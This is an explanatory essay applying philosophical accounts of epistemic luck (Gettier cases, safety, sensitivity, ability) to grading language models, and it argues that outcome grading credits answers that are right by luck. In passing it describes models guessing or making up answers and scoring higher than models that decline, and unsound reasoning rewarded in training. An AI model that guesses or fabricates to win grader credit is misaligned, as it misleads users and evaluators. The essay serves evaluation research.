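# When a model is right by luck and why outcome grading misses it

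## Right answers, right reasons and how models are graded

Philosophers call being right by accident epistemic luck. In the standard example, someone looks at a stopped clock, assumes it is running and reads 9:12, and by chance it is 9:12. Bertrand Russell used the case in *My Philosophical Development* to separate truth from knowledge, because the person has a true belief about the time but doesn't know the time. According to *knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018), the example goes back to Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948).

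Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can be right by accident in a similar way. A model given a four-option exam question on a subject its training barely covered will usually answer anyway, and will be correct about one time in four. If a model can work out 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at the other 40, its expected score is 70. About ten of those correct answers are guesses, and the score doesn't show which ones.

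A model may also reach a correct answer by reproducing training text, by using a *shortcut* (a cue that goes with the right answer in the data but doesn't make it right), or by reasoning. Telling these cases apart is harder than spotting guesses, as the clock example shows. The person looking at the clock isn't guessing, because a clock is a reasonable basis for a belief about the time.

### Why good grounds are not enough

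Before 1963 most philosophers held that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, and they have good grounds for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, the purpose of requiring good grounds was to rule out lucky guesses. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that a belief can meet all three conditions and still be true through other kinds of luck.

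Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that anyone who is justified in believing P and validly deduces Q from it is justified in believing Q. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is justified and true, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

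One repair is to require grounds that guarantee the truth. This would rule out luck, but it would also rule out most of what people ordinarily count as knowledge, because hardly any belief about the world has such grounds. Another repair forbids grounds that depend on a falsehood. That handles Smith, whose reasoning relied on the false claim that Jones would get the job, but not a case that Brian Skyrms devised in 1967. Pete strikes a match and believes it will light because matches of that brand always have. The match is the brand's first dud, but a stray burst of radiation ignites it just as he strikes it. Everything Pete relied on was true, yet he was right by luck, so checking a language model's reasoning line by line may not show whether it was right by luck too.

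So philosophers came to treat luck as a problem of its own. Smith and Pete both have good grounds for their beliefs, but those beliefs aren't connected to the facts in the right way. The main later proposals, *safety* and *sensitivity*, test that connection by considering what would have happened if things had gone a little differently or if the belief had been false, respectively.

### Harmless luck and harmful luck

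A person can be lucky and still have knowledge. Peter Unger pointed out in 1968 that the lone survivor of a plane crash is extraordinarily lucky to be alive and still knows that they survived. Mylan Engel drew a more useful distinction in 1992, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a bank robber whose mask slips for a moment, letting the teller recognise the robber as the bank president. This is *evidential luck*: the teller was lucky to get the evidence, but given that evidence, it is no accident that the teller's belief is true. *Veritic luck* is the harmful kind, where the belief is true by accident even given the evidence. Duncan Pritchard later recast the idea in terms of how the person formed the belief. That version suits language models better, since it is hard to list a model's evidence but fairly easy to run the model again.

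*Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) illustrates the two forms of veritic luck with farmyard examples. In the first, Roddy sees a sheep-shaped object in a field and believes that there is a sheep in the field. He has mistaken the object for a sheep, but his belief happens to be true because a real sheep is hidden behind it. Philosophers call this *intervening luck*. In the second, Barney looks at a real barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. He makes no mistake, but most of the things that look like barns in the district are façades, and he would have taken any of them for a barn. This is *environmental luck*.

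Suppose a model with a search tool is asked for a town's population in 2024. If the only page with the figure went online that morning, the answer depends partly on evidential luck, which no one should object to. If the model takes the number from the 2023 row by mistake, but the figure is the same for both years, the luck is intervening. If it reads the correct row of a correct table, but the search could just as easily have returned one of a dozen doctored copies, the luck is environmental.

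Philosophers disagree about whether Barney knows. In *Luck and normative achievements*, Guindon argues against making safety, the condition that Barney's belief fails, a requirement for knowledge. This dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to use the same model and search tool tomorrow, because tomorrow's answer may come from a doctored copy whether or not today's counts as knowledge.

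### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they give a final answer. *Outcome grading* scores a response only by whether its final answer is correct or passes a test. *Process grading* scores the steps that led to that answer.

A model asked to simplify 16/64 might write a trace that strikes out the 6 in both numbers, leaving 1/4. That answer is right, so an outcome grader gives it full marks. Striking out the 3s in 13/34 also leaves 1/4, which is wrong. A process grader who knows fractions would reject the step in both cases. The response on 16/64 is a *false positive*, meaning that the outcome grader marks it correct although its reasoning is unsound.

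*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes outcome grading, which matches the final answer against a stored label, as the dominant practice. It points out that a model that makes up an answer whenever it lacks evidence gets the same score as one that declines to answer, as long as the made-up answers are wrong. On a multiple-choice test, some of them will be right, so the model that makes up answers will score higher.

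There are sensible reasons to grade only the final answer. Comparing an answer with a key is easy and leaves little to argue about, whereas judging steps takes skill and time, and a trace may not faithfully record how the model got to its answer. Formal proofs are one case where grading the result is nearly the same as grading the reasoning, because the proof is the reasoning and a proof checker checks every inference in it.

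Grading also shapes models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model makes many attempts at problems whose results a machine can check, such as a number to compare with an answer key or a program to run against tests. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the result passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the rewarded ones more probable. The reward depends only on the final result, but the adjustment applies to the whole attempt, including its steps. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gets a 1, just as dividing both numbers by 16 does. Striking out the 3s in 13/34 gets a 0, so training may still weed out this method, depending partly on how often it gives the right answer.

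Process grading is still no substitute for outcome grading, because a sound explanation does not guarantee a sound result. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested language models on compiler optimisation and hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings of a training run), comparing how often their actions worked with how often their explanations matched the measured changes. In the domain where the observable signals revealed little about the underlying causes, the rate of working actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. In the domain where the signals revealed a lot, it was 30 points lower. The study covered only two domains, and the 95% interval on the 61-point difference between them is wide, from 33 to 91.

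### The model's answer and the user's belief

When a user believes a model's correct answer, both the answer and the belief are correct, but one can be correct by luck while the other isn't. In Pritchard's example, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city, asks the first person she meets for directions and receives good ones. On most accounts, Jenny now knows the way, although the credit belongs mainly to her informant.

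Pritchard also points out that "reliable informant" can mean either someone with a reliable ability in the subject or someone whose information won't mislead you. A weak model behind a filter that withholds every wrong answer won't mislead anyone, but its own ability is still poor. Conversely, a user who relies on an excellent model can still be misled if they can't tell its replies from those of a dozen bad imitations. That user is in Barney's position.

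Tests on a model assess its output by examining how it reached an answer and what the same way of answering produces in other cases. What a user can safely believe depends on this and on the user's circumstances, such as which other sources they could as easily have consulted.

### Whether a model has to believe anything

The philosophy is about beliefs, and whether language models have any is an open question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version of the view that they do, on which models can have mental states without having the human versions of them, much as animals can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have intentionality, the capacity of a thought to be about something. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks the narrower, more tractable question of whether a model's outputs fit together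 as if they came from a stable set of beliefs. This description often didn't help with early models. It predicts the behaviour of highly capable models well, although a sceptic could accept that result and still deny that the models believe anything.

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) rewrote five philosophical definitions of knowledge to apply to language models. In the table, *p* is the claim in question.

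| Knowledge as | Version for a language model | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true; the model has high confidence in *p* and in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | Ask about *p*, its consequences and possible contradictions |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true; the model has high confidence in it; there is a rationale for it | Check the written reasoning, or trace *p* to training text that states it |
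| A basic state that nothing else defines | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | None recommended |
| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Trace the answer to reliable data, or examine the model's internal workings |
| Belief that supports correct predictions | The model probably has true belief, in the sense of the top row, about *p* and its relevant consequences | As for true belief, over relevant consequences only |

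Whether a single answer counts as knowledge can depend on the definition. Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether platypuses are mammals. It said that they are and that they have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore fails the true-belief definition, but it meets the justified one because its step-by-step explanation was correct, and the predictive one because mammals mostly don't lay eggs.

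People also disagree about whether language models currently know anything. A survey in the same paper had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said models don't know anything and 11% said they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said they don't and 34% said they do. The virtue definition was the most popular, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreeing with it.

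The five include neither safety nor sensitivity. The omission is odd, since the paper cites Robert Nozick for justified true belief, and Pritchard names Nozick as the foremost defender of sensitivity. It is also unfortunate, because both conditions are easy to restate without beliefs. The clock has no beliefs, for example, but its reading of 9:12 is still right by accident.

Testing an answer for luck requires the answer, a standard of correctness and a *method*. The method is how the answer was produced, and it stays fixed while the circumstances change. A language model's method includes its trained parameters, the prompt, any tools and the sampling settings. Chacón Sartori takes a similar approach, using functional criteria to apply words such as "grounded" to outputs and leaving open whether models really understand anything.

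A correct answer is *grounded* if a competent route led to it and would also succeed in similar cases. It is *lucky* if the route could easily have led to a wrong answer, or didn't depend on what makes this one correct. If a clock has stopped at 9:12, someone who looks at it only at 9:12 can't tell it from a working one, but looking again at 9:20 will usually reveal the difference.

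## Three conditions that exclude luck: safety, sensitivity and ability

Looking at a stopped clock a second time tests for luck because the true time has changed while the method has stayed the same. Philosophers have tried to turn tests like this into exact conditions on knowledge. Many of them use the idea of a *possible world*, a complete way that things could have been. A world is close to the actual one if little would have to change to make it actual. A world where someone looked at the clock a minute later is close, because that could easily have happened, while a world where nobody ever invented clocks is distant.

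Sensitivity and safety both concern how well a belief matches the facts across possible worlds, but they differ in which worlds matter. The ability condition concerns whether the believer's competence explains why the belief is true.

### Sensitivity and adherence

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from his *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), adds two conditions to true belief. One is sensitivity: "If p were not true, S would not believe that p", where S is a person and p is a claim. The test is whether S still believes p in the closest worlds where p is false. In the closest worlds where it isn't 9:12, it is 9:11 or 9:13, and someone looking at the stopped clock still believes that it is 9:12, so the belief is insensitive.

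A belief can also be sensitive and still have little to do with the truth. Nozick imagines a man floating in a tank while operators stimulate his brain to give him beliefs, including the belief that he is floating in a tank. He wouldn't believe this if he weren't in the tank, so the belief is sensitive. But the operators could have given him any other belief instead, including that he wasn't in a tank.

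Nozick therefore added *adherence*, the condition that if p were true, S would believe it. He meant this to cover nearby worlds where p is still true but other things are different, so a belief can fail the condition even though p is true and S believes it. The man in the tank fails because in some of those worlds the operators give him a different belief. A newspaper reader in an example from Gilbert Harman also fails. A dictator has been killed, and the first editions report it. Later editions falsely deny it, and everyone who sees the denials stops believing the report. One reader happens to miss them and still believes the truth. Nozick says that a belief *tracks* the truth when it meets both conditions.

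Both conditions also need a clause about the method. Suppose a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her that he was fine, so she would believe that he was well either way. Yet she surely knows that he is well, because she can see him. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, sets out how Nozick revised the conditions to deal with this:

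- **Sensitivity:** if p were false, and S used method M to settle whether p, S would not come to believe p through M.
- **Adherence:** if p were true, and S used M to settle whether p, S would come to believe p through M.

If the grandmother had looked at a sick grandson, she would have seen that he was sick. What the family would have told her no longer matters, because listening to them is a different method.

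Barrington shows how much depends on how one describes the method. If the method is "looking at her grandson", and he would be sitting with a book if he were unwell, she would think he was just enjoying the book and still believe he was well. Her belief is then insensitive, even though she is watching him tear around the garden. Narrowing the method to "watching him run around" doesn't help if he would still run when sick, only sluggishly, and she would attribute the sluggishness to his getting fat. Narrowing it further, to "watching him tear around", builds her evidence into the method. The test then considers only worlds where he is ill but still tears around, so no belief formed this way could be sensitive.

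The description of a method has to be narrow enough to exclude other routes to the belief, and broad enough to let the evidence change when the facts do. For a language model, if the description includes every word of the prompt, the facts stated in the question can't change, so we can't test whether the answer would have changed with them.

### Safety

According to the safety condition, a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard as its foremost defenders, and their versions differ.

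Sosa's 1999 version of safety is the shortest: if S were to believe p, p would be true. He allows no close world in which S believes p on the same basis and p is false. In Williamson's 2000 version, someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". He is equally strict, but he doesn't offer safety as a way to decide who knows what. On his view, whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would already say that the person knows. That may well be right about the concept, but it makes his version hard to use as an independent test.

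Pritchard's version, from papers published between 2007 and 2009, is more lenient about remote errors. S's belief is safe if it remains true in most of the nearby worlds, and all of the very close ones, where S forms a belief about the same matter in the same way as in the actual world.

The clause about very close worlds matters because of lotteries. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on epistemic luck, Pritchard in 2005 counted a true belief as lucky if it was false in most nearby worlds where the person formed it in the same way. Suppose Lottie holds a ticket for a lottery with very long odds. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She correctly concludes from the odds that her ticket lost. Most philosophers say she doesn't know this yet, but would if she read the result in a reliable newspaper. Her belief is false in only a tiny fraction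 of nearby worlds, so a majority rule would not count it as lucky.

The case is odd because newspapers misprint results more often than a given ticket wins a national lottery, so Lottie's reasoning is less likely to mislead her than the paper is. Pritchard concludes that the closeness of an error matters more than its probability. Lottie would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a misprint has to get past a newspaper's checks. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a single fault in a typesetting machine looks like a smaller change than seven balls all landing on the right numbers. If closeness is just the amount that would have to change, Lottie can't learn the result from the paper either.

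### Why safety and sensitivity are not equivalent

Nozick uses an arrow for "if this were so, that would be so". With B(p) for "S believes p", the two conditions, leaving out the method, are:

- Sensitivity: not-p → not-B(p)
- Safety: B(p) → p

Safety and sensitivity are *contrapositives*, meaning that swapping the two halves of one and negating both gives the other. With an ordinary "if", a statement and its contrapositive always have the same truth value, as with "if it's a dog, it's a mammal" and "if it isn't a mammal, it isn't a dog". With conditionals about what would have happened, the truth values can differ. In an example from David Lewis, Olga went to a party and Boris stayed away to avoid her. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away, because he would then have gone.

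On the usual treatment, sensitivity concerns the closest worlds where p is false, which may be very remote, while safety concerns only close worlds where S believes p. Šuster, in *Knowledge and Conditionals of (Dis)connection*, disagrees with this treatment and argues that conditions on knowledge call for conditionals that do contrapose, within limits of relevance.

Pritchard illustrates the difference between sensitivity and safety with Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats. A few minutes later he believes, correctly, that it is in the basement. If a damaged chute had stopped the bag on the third floor, he would still have believed that it was in the basement, so his belief is insensitive. But the bag could not easily have got stuck, so the belief is safe, and most people would say that he knows. If the chute had a snag that the bag very nearly caught on,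 the belief would no longer be safe, and it would also stop seeming like knowledge.

Much of what people know through induction fails the sensitivity condition. Barrington's example is the belief that Socrates, as he took the hemlock, was not thinking about the new PlayStation. We are about as certain of this as of anything about Socrates. Yet in the closest worlds where he was thinking about it, which are extremely remote, we would presumably still believe that he wasn't.

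Beliefs that are sensitive but unsafe are harder to find. The usual example comes from Alvin Goldman. Mary has an unreliable thermometer that happens to show her correct temperature, 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. In another close world she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief, so her belief is unsafe. Nozick's method clause weakens this example because it restricts the test to worlds in which Mary uses the thermometer to reach a belief. A better example would be a thermometer that is accurate up to 39°C and shows 38°C for anything higher. If Mary's temperature had been 37.9°C or 38.1°C, she would have noticed. If it had been 39.5°C, which could easily have happened, she would have believed it was 38°C.

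Sensitivity also conflicts with *closure*, the principle that someone who knows p, and knows that p entails q, knows q. People know that they have hands, and that anyone with hands is not a handless brain in a vat being fed false experiences. By closure, they know that they are not such a brain. The belief about hands is sensitive, because someone who had lost their hands in an accident would notice. But the belief about the vat is insensitive, because a brain in a vat would still believe that it wasn't one, so it isn't knowledge if knowledge requires sensitivity. Nozick accepted this and denied that closure always holds. Safety avoids the problem because, if the belief about hands is safe, the person is not a deceived brain in any close world, so the belief about the vat is safe too.

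Defenders of sensitivity can also apply the condition to a person's reasons instead of to the belief, as *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* does. A true belief then counts as knowledge if it rests on reasons that would not have existed had the belief been false. According to the paper, this version preserves closure and deals with lotteries.

### Necessary truths and globalised safety

Mathema, another of Pritchard's characters, works out 12 × 13 on a calculator, gets 156 and believes it. The calculator is broken and produces numbers at random, so Mathema doesn't know that 12 × 13 is 156. But his belief is trivially safe, because 12 × 13 = 156 is a necessary truth. It holds in every possible world, so there is no close world in which he believes it and is wrong. Sensitivity doesn't help either, since there is no world in which 12 × 13 is anything else, and Nozick admitted that sensitivity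 could not be a condition for knowing necessary truths.

Any arithmetic question put to a language model raises the same difficulty. If a model correctly guesses "156", that answer could not have been false, but the model could easily have guessed "157".

Pritchard solves this by considering all the beliefs the method would produce in similar circumstances, including beliefs in other claims. His condition, *globalised safety*, requires that the method could not easily have produced any false answer to questions of this kind. Mathema's belief fails this condition because his calculator could easily have shown 157. The change also matters for contingent truths. When Barney looks at the one real barn among the façades and thinks "that is a barn", his belief is about that particular building, which could hardly have failed to be a barn. But he could easily have looked at a façade instead and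 falsely thought the same about it.

It is difficult to say which other beliefs count. Some limit is needed, because anyone could easily have believed something false about something. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* compares three proposals. Pritchard counts every belief the person would form on the same basis. Williamson counts beliefs in similar claims on a similar basis. Jaakko Hirvelä counts beliefs that belong to the same inquiry and come from the same competent method.

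A case by Sven Bernecker illustrates the trouble. Mia walks into a football bar and asks a customer how a match ended. He correctly says it was a draw. The regulars are reliable about who won but often get the score wrong, and the customer could easily have told her it was 1–1 when it was 2–2. Mia seems to know that the match was a draw, although she could easily have got a false belief from the same source. A defender of safety can reply that her basis was being told that the match was a draw, or that "who won?" and "what was the score?" are different inquiries. Either reply works, but without an agreed account of bases or of which claims count as similar, the defender can't show that it is more than a convenient choice.

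Zhao's own argument is meant to hold however one makes that choice. It consists of two cases that seem to need opposite treatment.

Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for MI6, whether the service secretly keeps a collection of living brains in vats. Novak mistakenly thinks it does, but he wants to keep this from Roger, so he says no. Roger believes him and is right, but only because Novak's lie and mistake cancel out. Still, Roger could not easily have ended up with a false belief about the brains, because the technology doesn't exist, and Novak is reliable on every other subject. Roger's belief counts as unsafe only if we also consider another belief he could easily have formed from Novak's answer, the false belief that Novak himself thinks there are no brains.

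Zhao adapts a case from Jennifer Lackey in which Stella, a creationist, teaches biology. She thinks her job is to teach whatever the evidence best supports, so she consults good sources and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Most philosophers would say her pupils now know where modern humans came from, but the pupils could easily have formed the false belief that Stella believes what she taught them. If a false belief about what the speaker believes makes Roger's belief unsafe, it makes the pupils' belief unsafe too, and if it doesn't count, Roger's belief is safe.

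One could reply that something other than safety separates the two. Stella's careful use of sources explains why what she says is true, whereas nobody's competence explains why Novak's answer is true. This seems to describe the difference well, but the reply has a drawback, because Roger's belief looks like a plain case of being right by luck, which safety was supposed to exclude.

Collin (2018), in *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths*, gives a simpler counterexample. Gullible Joe believes whatever appears on a toy ball when he shakes it, and knows nothing about where the ball came from. The ball happens to display only necessary truths about identity, such as that water is H₂O. None of the beliefs Joe gets from it could have been false, so they are safe even in the globalised sense, but he doesn't know any of them. Copying from a flawless answer key would give the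 same result. Collin proposes replacing ways the world could have been with ways the world might be for all the believer can tell.

### Ability

Joe's ball never misleads him, but his being right owes little to his own skill. Pritchard makes a similar point with a character called Temp, who reads a room's temperature from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Whenever Temp looks, a hidden helper has adjusted the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp can't go wrong, so his beliefs are safe, but Pritchard denies that he knows the temperature. A working thermometer's reading depends on the room's temperature, but here that dependence is reversed, and Temp's abilities have nothing to do with his being right.

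Pritchard argues that no condition of the same type as safety could exclude Temp, because such conditions only require belief and fact to match across a range of possible worlds, whichever depends on the other. This is less clear for sensitivity than he suggests. Suppose the thermometer shows 21°C. If it had shown 19°C instead, the helper would have cooled the room to 19°C, and Temp would have correctly believed that it was 19°C. But if the room had not been at 21°C because the helper had fallen asleep, Temp would still have believed that it was. His belief is therefore sensitive only if we assume, as Pritchard does in describing the case, that the helper never fails.

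Some philosophers reject Pritchard's verdict on Temp. Hudson (2014), in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, agrees with Christoph Kelp that Pritchard's own theory implies that Temp does know. Hudson argues that Pritchard should add a requirement he calls "true description" if Pritchard wants to deny this.

For Pritchard, a cognitive ability is a disposition to form beliefs that is reliable and fits in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. Reliability alone is not enough. In one example, Alvin has a brain lesion whose one odd effect is to make him believe he has a brain lesion. That process can't produce a false belief, but it is a malfunction, not a skill. But people can have an ability without being able to explain it. Philosophers often mention the expert who sorts day-old chicks by sex with great accuracy and can't say how.

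The *ability condition* requires that the success be creditable to the competence of whoever or whatever produced it. Accounts differ on how much of the credit must go to that competence.

The weak version requires only that the belief is true and comes from an ability. This excludes Temp and Alvin, but not Roddy and his hidden sheep, because Roddy's eyesight is fine and he used it.

In the strong version, the belief has to be true *because of* the ability. Sosa uses a condition of this kind in his later work, where he calls a belief *adroit* if it comes from competence and *apt* if it is true because it is adroit. John Greco also explains knowledge in terms of the believer's abilities. Roddy's belief now fails, since it is true because of the hidden sheep. But Barney's belief passes, because he is looking at a real barn in good light and his eyesight explains why he is right.

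One could reply that Barney lacks the relevant ability, because abilities depend on surroundings and nobody can pick out barns by eye in a district full of façades. Pritchard answers with the example of a pianist playing in a room surrounded by water. The walls could give way at any moment, and she can't play underwater, but while they hold she is using the same ability she uses anywhere else. Similarly, Barney could easily have been looking at a façade, but he is looking at a real barn and using his ordinary ability to recognise one.

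Strengthening the condition to exclude Barney would make it even harder to count Jenny as knowing. She seems to know the way, but the strong version already has trouble with her because most of the credit belongs to the stranger who gave her directions. A weaker version would let in both Jenny and Barney. So Pritchard stops relying on a single condition. In his *anti-luck virtue epistemology*, S knows p if and only if S's belief is true and safe, comes from S's relevant abilities, and owes its safe success to them to a significant degree. Barney fails on safety and Temp on ability, while Jenny passes because she used some judgement of her own. For instance, she would have ignored an obvious tourist or plainly absurd directions.

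*Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Twin Earth* (2014) also argues that ability-based accounts of knowledge need a separate condition against luck. This fits what *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* calls a "modest" view, on which the anti-luck condition is only one necessary part of knowledge. On a "robust" view, any true belief that meets the condition is knowledge.

### Five cases compared

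In each case in the table, the textbook verdict is that the person does not know. If the belief fails to meet a condition, that condition therefore gives the textbook verdict.

| Case | Sensitivity | Simple safety | Globalised safety | Strong ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock: it shows the right time by coincidence | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Lottery ticket: Lottie infers from the odds that she lost | Fails | Fails | Fails | Seems to pass |
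| Fake barns: Barney sees the one real barn | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Temp: a helper makes the room match the thermometer | Passes if the helper never slips | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Mathema: a broken calculator gives the right product | Doesn't apply | Passes trivially | Fails | Fails |

It is unclear whether Lottie meets the strong ability condition, because it is hard to say what besides her ability could explain her success. Given the odds, it would be strange to call it good luck that her ticket lost.

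No single condition excludes all five cases. Globalised safety comes closest, excluding all but Temp's, which even the weak version of ability excludes. But sensitivity and strong ability together would also exclude all five, so these cases can't show which pair is right. To decide that, we need cases where someone does have knowledge. Ernie's case counts against sensitivity because he knows where the rubbish is even though his belief is insensitive. Jenny's case counts against strong ability.

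The row for fake barns is also less certain than it looks. The textbook verdict, which Nozick shared, is that Barney, the man looking at the barn, doesn't know. *Saving safety from counterexamples* (Grundmann 2020) cites an experiment by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann which suggests that most expert epistemologists disagree with that verdict. Guindon cites another experiment, in which older people were less willing than younger ones to say that the person knows. If Barney does know, the strong version of ability gives the right result and safety is too strict.

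### Knowledge that could easily have been an error

Several philosophers have looked for clearer examples of knowledge without safety. The best known is from Juan Comesaña's *Unsafe Knowledge* (2005). Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has Judy stand at a crossroads and tell the guests to turn left. Andy doesn't want Michael to come, so if Michael turns up, Judy is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to Adam's house, down the road to the right. Juan thinks seriously about coming disguised as Michael, but decides against it. Judy tells him to turn left, and he seems to know where the party is. If he had worn the costume, she would have told him the same thing, but his belief would have been false because the party would have moved.

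Kelp questioned whether the world with the costume is close, since in that world Juan is in disguise, Judy mistakes him for Michael, she makes a phone call, and the party moves to another house. Grundmann defends safety but rejects this argument, because all the differences follow from one decision and the arrangements behind them were already in place. If we measured distance by counting the facts that differ, we could not even say that there would have been a nuclear war if Nixon had pressed the button.

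Kelp's own example is close to the stopped clock. Russell comes downstairs at 8:22 and reads the time from a working clock. A demon would have made the clock show 8:22 if he had come down a little earlier or later, but it didn't have to act. Russell seems to know the time, although he could easily have been wrong. Tomas Bogardus replied that the belief was safe because Russell had already decided when to come down, so by then there was no close world in which the demon interfered. Grundmann objects that only the method should be held fixed across close worlds, and Russell's decision is not part of his method.

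Grundmann's own defence relies on the claim that a method can include external conditions, such as the conditions of observation, as well as what goes on in the believer's head. A defender of safety could then say that Juan's method was relying on an honest guide. If he had come as Michael, Judy would have been deceiving him, so he would have been using a different method, and his mistake would not count.

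The danger is that this could let any lucky belief pass. Barney's method could be described as "looking at real barns", and that of the person with the stopped clock as "reading a clock that shows the right time". Grundmann accepts that we can't hold fixed whatever part of the surroundings we like. He considers someone who happens to look at a clock during the one minute a day when it works, and denies that the method is "reading the clock while it works". Neither the normal stimuli nor the purpose of the method determines how to describe it here, so the description depends on the person's intentions, and people intend to use clocks that work all day. This answer is reasonable for the clock but leaves a lot to judgement in less clear cases. Grundmann thinks that, given a clear enough rule for describing methods, even the robust view has no successful counterexamples.

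Guindon's objection starts from other achievements that exclude luck, so it doesn't depend on a convincing counterexample. An action isn't morally worthy if the agent did the right thing by accident. But suppose Danny runs into a smoke-filled house to save her dog, on a day when the elderly couple next door, who rarely go out, happen to be away. If they had been at home, she would still have gone for the dog, and that would have been wrong. Danny deserves credit for what she did, even though she could easily have done the wrong thing. Guindon argues that justified belief works the same way. At least some knowledge is an achievement of this kind, so unless there is a special reason to treat it differently, we should expect that it needn't be safe either.

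Guindon grants that this doesn't strictly follow, and knowledge may be a special case. Pritchard draws on Edward Craig's suggestion that people developed the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. Someone who needs information wants a source that won't mislead them, so it matters a great deal whether the source could easily have been wrong. People don't need the concept of a worthy action to choose an informant.

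Guindon also gives a direct example, in which Fahim sees red walls in a gallery and believes that they are red. The owner had meant to paint them white and light them with red spotlights, but the shop sold her blue paint by mistake, so she left the walls red and the spotlights off. Guindon thinks that Fahim obviously knows that the walls are red. In an example from the safety literature, Sally sees red shoes under red lights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it for granted that she doesn't know that they are red if the shop could easily have put out white ones. The two verdicts are compatible if it matters whether the threat is actually present. The red lights are shining on Sally's shoes, but the ones in the gallery are off. Guindon suggests that the same difference might separate Fahim from Barney, since the façades really are there.

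### Why no single condition settles every case

Temp is always right, but only while a helper he has never met stays at the controls. If the helper left, Temp's beliefs would stop being safe although nothing about Temp had changed. Barney has the opposite problem. His eyesight would serve him well almost anywhere else, but his belief is unsafe where he is. Safety depends on a method's present surroundings, whereas ability is something the believer can take to new ones. The weak language model behind a filter is in Temp's position, because its users are safe only as long as the filter is there.

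Sensitivity is too strict as a general requirement for knowledge. Ernie knows that his rubbish is in the basement, even though his belief rests on how the chute usually works and would have been the same if this bag had got stuck. But sensitivity still matters, because if it were really important whether this bag had arrived, he would have to go down and look.

All of these verdicts also depend on how we describe the method. The method behind the belief that it is 9:12 is reliable almost everywhere if we describe it as "reading a clock", but it gives the right time only twice a day if we describe it as "reading this clock", because this clock has stopped.

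## From the conditions to quantities that can be measured

Nobody can observe other possible worlds, but a tester can run a language model on a thousand questions and count the errors. To learn anything about luck from that count, the tester first has to restate the conditions as rates.

### Probabilities in place of possible worlds

Sherrilyn Roush reformulated Nozick's two conditions in terms of probabilities in *Tracking Truth* (2005). *Sensitivity and Closure* (Roush 2012) restates them, and safety has a natural counterpart of the same form. Below, b(p) means "the method gives the answer p", which takes the place of belief, and the vertical bar means "given that".

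- **Sensitivity:** P(not-b(p) | not-p), the chance that the method withholds the answer p when p is false.
- **Adherence:** P(b(p) | p), the chance that the method gives the answer p when p is true.
- **Safety:** P(p | b(p)), the chance that p is true when the method gives that answer in a nearby case.

Globalised safety becomes the chance that the method gives a correct answer, not necessarily the same one each time, to a question drawn from the neighbourhood. A benchmark score already has this form, but its neighbourhood is whatever questions the benchmark's makers collected, and few of them may be close to any given answer.

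Nozick's test uses the most similar worlds where p is false, but Roush thinks similarity is the wrong criterion. Suppose you are looking at a tree. In one possible world, a tiny cosmic ray has vaporised the tree and settled in its place, where by chance it looks exactly like a tree. That world is physically more like the actual one than a world where landscapers have removed the tree. We would expect you to notice the landscapers' work, but the possibility of the cosmic ray doesn't threaten your knowledge, because it is far too improbable. A conditional probability covers every case where p is false and weights each one by its probability.

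Arló-Costa (2006), in a review of *Tracking Truth*, objected that Roush never settles whose probabilities these are, and that a conditional probability differs from a claim about what would have happened. Genin, in *Tracking and Statistical Knowledge*, adds that some claims have no frequency, since the true value of a statistical parameter is a fixed fact and not one draw from many. These are serious objections to a theory of knowledge, but they matter less to a tester. Whoever writes the test questions decides how many of them have each answer, so the probabilities are shares of runs on a declared set. A tester can also build the false case instead of searching for one. Old exam questions whose answer isn't 30 will differ in many ways from those whose answer is 30. A question with one number changed and everything else left alone is much closer to what Nozick had in mind.

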